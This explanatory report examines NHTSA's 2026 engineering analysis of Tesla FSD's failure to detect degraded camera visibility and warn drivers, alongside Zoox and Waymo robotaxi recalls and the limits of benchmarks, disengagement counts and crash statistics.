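Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to alert the driver when the cameras' view becomes too poor.

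The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. A pedestrian died in one of them, according to Axios (2024). NHTSA's opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

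On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The new notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It defines the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

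In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, all in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A detection benchmark would count the missed vehicle as an error but would not measure the missing warning, which is the subject of the investigation.

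The investigation leaves out some conditions that benchmarks include. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear. According to the letter, wipers may deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some bright light. A benchmark that adds rain streaks to an image, with no wipers, therefore tests a different problem from the one NHTSA is investigating.

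### How early a warning has to come

A warning is useful only if the driver still has time to act. If a car travels at speed *v*, the delay before it starts braking is *t*, and it then slows at a rate *a*, it can stop within a distance *d* if

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour) in fog when a stopped lorry becomes visible 100 metres ahead. The driver takes two seconds to start braking after an alert, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared. If the car alerts the driver as soon as the lorry becomes visible, it stops after about 95 metres. If the alert comes one second later, the car hits the lorry at about 60 kilometres an hour.

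NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla to break the delay into stages. For each condition, it wants the time from the obscured area first coming into view to the software recognising it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to the system switching off. It also wants to know whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it hands over control.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked the company why. A driver looking away from the screen could miss a silent message.

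False alarms are one possible reason for a milder alert. Suppose visibility is poor for one minute in every thousand, and a monitor catches 95% of these minutes but also gives an alert in 1% of clear ones. In 1,000 hours of driving, it would give 57 correct alerts and about 600 false ones, and drivers might learn to ignore it. With a higher threshold, the monitor would give fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of correct and false detections for two versions of its "Vision Failsafe" software, and for any trade-offs the company saw when it reduced unnecessary braking.

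The letter also requests the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with physical measures such as visibility range. These figures could be used directly in the stopping formula, unlike an average precision score at "severity 3", which gives neither the distance of the missed objects nor the visibility in metres.

### Tesla's position

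Tesla states on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports, citing Reuters, that Tesla requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. NHTSA is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to act.

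In its letter, the agency lists 15 public claims about FSD and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

Tesla also began developing an update to its degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. In April 2025 the company also announced a "direct photon-counting" feature. The notice that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), records Tesla's claim that this feature eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If it works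 on raw camera readings, as the name suggests, it could recover detail that the image processor discards, but not detail in pixels that the sun has pushed to their maximum value. Glare was also only one of the conditions in the crashes.

NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla concluded about radar.

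Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, driver alerts and the details of each crash. The investigation was still open then, and the memo contains no finding on the alleged defect.

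### A robotaxi in smoke

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its software has to handle poor visibility itself or get help from remote staff. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke hiding an active fire scene that nobody had marked with cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under a remote worker's guidance, and emergency responders placed cones across two of the three lanes.

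Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles. Its report to NHTSA, the US regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), states that the software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind. It first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then released new software on 15 July.

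Zoox did not fill in the report form's field for the cause of the defect. Smoke might have hidden the scene from the cameras, produced false LiDAR points, or confused software that had adequate data from another sensor. Testing for each of these would require a different benchmark. The usual benchmarks might miss the problem because smoke is not one of the ten object classes in the nuScenes score, so a detector loses no points for failing to report it.

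### Failures with a clear view

Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes show that a car can misjudge a road even with no reported problem in its sensor data. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted for 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible explanations. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software to recognise these zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company finished installing the updated software by 29 June.

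The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the last three came after Waymo released another software update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

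California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. The company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It filed another the same day over intersections where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

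A corruption benchmark would be a poor way to find these failures, since they can occur even with uncorrupted data. Adding fog to a recording of a closed lane might make a car's behaviour worse, but a tester would first need such recordings and a score that penalises driving into the lane. An overall crash rate can also hide these failures. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true even if they repeatedly enter closed lanes.

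### Cleaning, slowing, handing over and stopping

The mildest response to a degraded sensor is to restore its view, for example by wiping or washing a camera's window or changing the exposure when the sun is in the picture. Tesla's release notes for a December 2024 update mention better camera cleaning and handling of blocked cameras. Cleaning cannot remove fog or smoke from the air, so the car also needs a way to reduce the danger while its view is poor.

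Slowing down shortens the distance the car needs to stop. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car that can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead can stop in time from about 83 kilometres an hour. If that distance falls to 25 metres, the limit is about 56. The software has to estimate the detection distance to choose the right speed, but in fog there may be no object in view to measure it against.

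A self-driving car can detect a hazard correctly and still respond inadequately. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. They would have passed a test that scored only whether the software detected the water.

Tesla's FSD hands control to a person who is already in the driver's seat but may not be paying attention. Zoox's remote staff instead guide a robotaxi that has to stay safe on its own until help arrives. In the smoke incident, they guided the car out of the fire scene after it had stopped.

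Some robotaxis have checks that do not depend on the main object tracker. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns a Zoox car that could lose track of a person lying beside it and start to move. The report describes a parallel system that detects impacts and notifies the remote team. Such a system could detect a collision that the tracker missed, but only after the impact.

If neither the software nor a person can continue safely, the car can stop, but not every stop is safe. The Zoox car stopped inside an active fire scene. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA complained in a letter to robotaxi companies that some robotaxis had driven into emergency scenes and others had blocked the way.

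A car stopped on a freeway is also a hazard. Lambert (2026) reports in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* that a Tesla was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, with its driver assistance active, before a fatal rear-end collision. Whatever caused the stop, a test of fault handling should distinguish stopping in a live lane from reaching the shoulder or an exit. Reaching the shoulder takes longer and requires sensors that still work well enough to change lanes.

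Operators can also narrow the operational design domain to keep cars away from conditions they handle badly. After the flooding problem, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, as NHTSA noted when it acknowledged the recall. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is a larger restriction of the same kind. Such restrictions work well for conditions that operators can predict from forecasts and road-closure notices, but they give little protection against an unexpected smoke cloud or a sensor that fails during a trip.

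### Fault rates, disengagements and spoofing

Developers can't turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk without knowing how often a fault occurs and how long it lasts. The documents on EA26002, the Zoox smoke recall and Waymo's June recall give neither figure for any camera, LiDAR or radar. Duration can matter as much as frequency. If a camera fails once every 1,000 hours, it is unavailable for 0.00006% of the time if each failure lasts two seconds, but 0.05%, or 900 times as long, if each lasts half an hour. Yu and colleagues observed that a bad connection can freeze data for more than a minute, which gives a possible duration but no rate.

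Disengagement counts don't reliably show how well a self-driving system handles sensor faults or bad weather, because they also depend on where the system is tested and how cautious the test driver is. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving, either because it detects a problem or because a person takes over. A careful test driver who takes over at the first sign of fog adds to the count, even though doing so may prevent a crash. A company that never tests in fog has no such disengagements to report. If one company records 20 disengagements in 10,000 kilometres of fog and another records 20 in 100,000 kilometres of sunshine, the second company's rate is ten times lower, but this isn't evidence that its sensors are more reliable. A useful study would need data on the weather, the sensor involved, the duration of the fault and the reason for each takeover.

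Researchers have shown on closed roads that spoofing can hide a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR. NHTSA links the nine Tesla crashes to glare, fog and dust. Neither its documents nor the Zoox smoke and June Waymo recall reports list spoofing as a cause of any incident. This is weak evidence about how often spoofing happens, because NHTSA selected the Tesla crashes for poor visibility. Tracing a crash to a false LiDAR signal would also require the sensor's recorded data. An object list might show only that a pedestrian disappeared, which an ordinary detection error could also cause.

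### Missing reports and disputed causes

The count of nine Tesla crashes is incomplete. The cases came from Tesla, the media and reports that an NHTSA order requires companies to file for certain crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD active. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents that may be relevant. The count also leaves out cases in which drivers took over in time, which could show how often the warnings worked.

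The number of injuries is unclear. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injury and one death, perhaps because the agency counts the fatal crash as an injury incident. FOX 13 Seattle reports a fatal crash and two others with injuries.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars doesn't give a crash rate, because the 3.2 million includes every car in which anyone has ever activated FSD in the US, however briefly. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward. The data would help, but the request doesn't separate fog or glare from clear weather, and the period begins after the fatal crash of November 2023. Even with perfect mileage figures, the rate would be uncertain because there were so few crashes. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would run from about 4 to 17.

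Some of the technical evidence is confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's responses has no public version because Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers marked material in a presentation on photon counting. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, but without this material outside researchers cannot check whether a feature works in glare or compare Tesla's failures with simulated ones.

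The cause of a crash can also remain in dispute even when the basic facts are clear. A driver who looks away, a monitor that gives no alert and a detector that misses a car may all contribute to the same collision. Tesla's estimate that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes concerns only one of these causes. Replaying a crash recording through the new software could show whether the alert would have come sooner, but not whether the driver would have braked in time.
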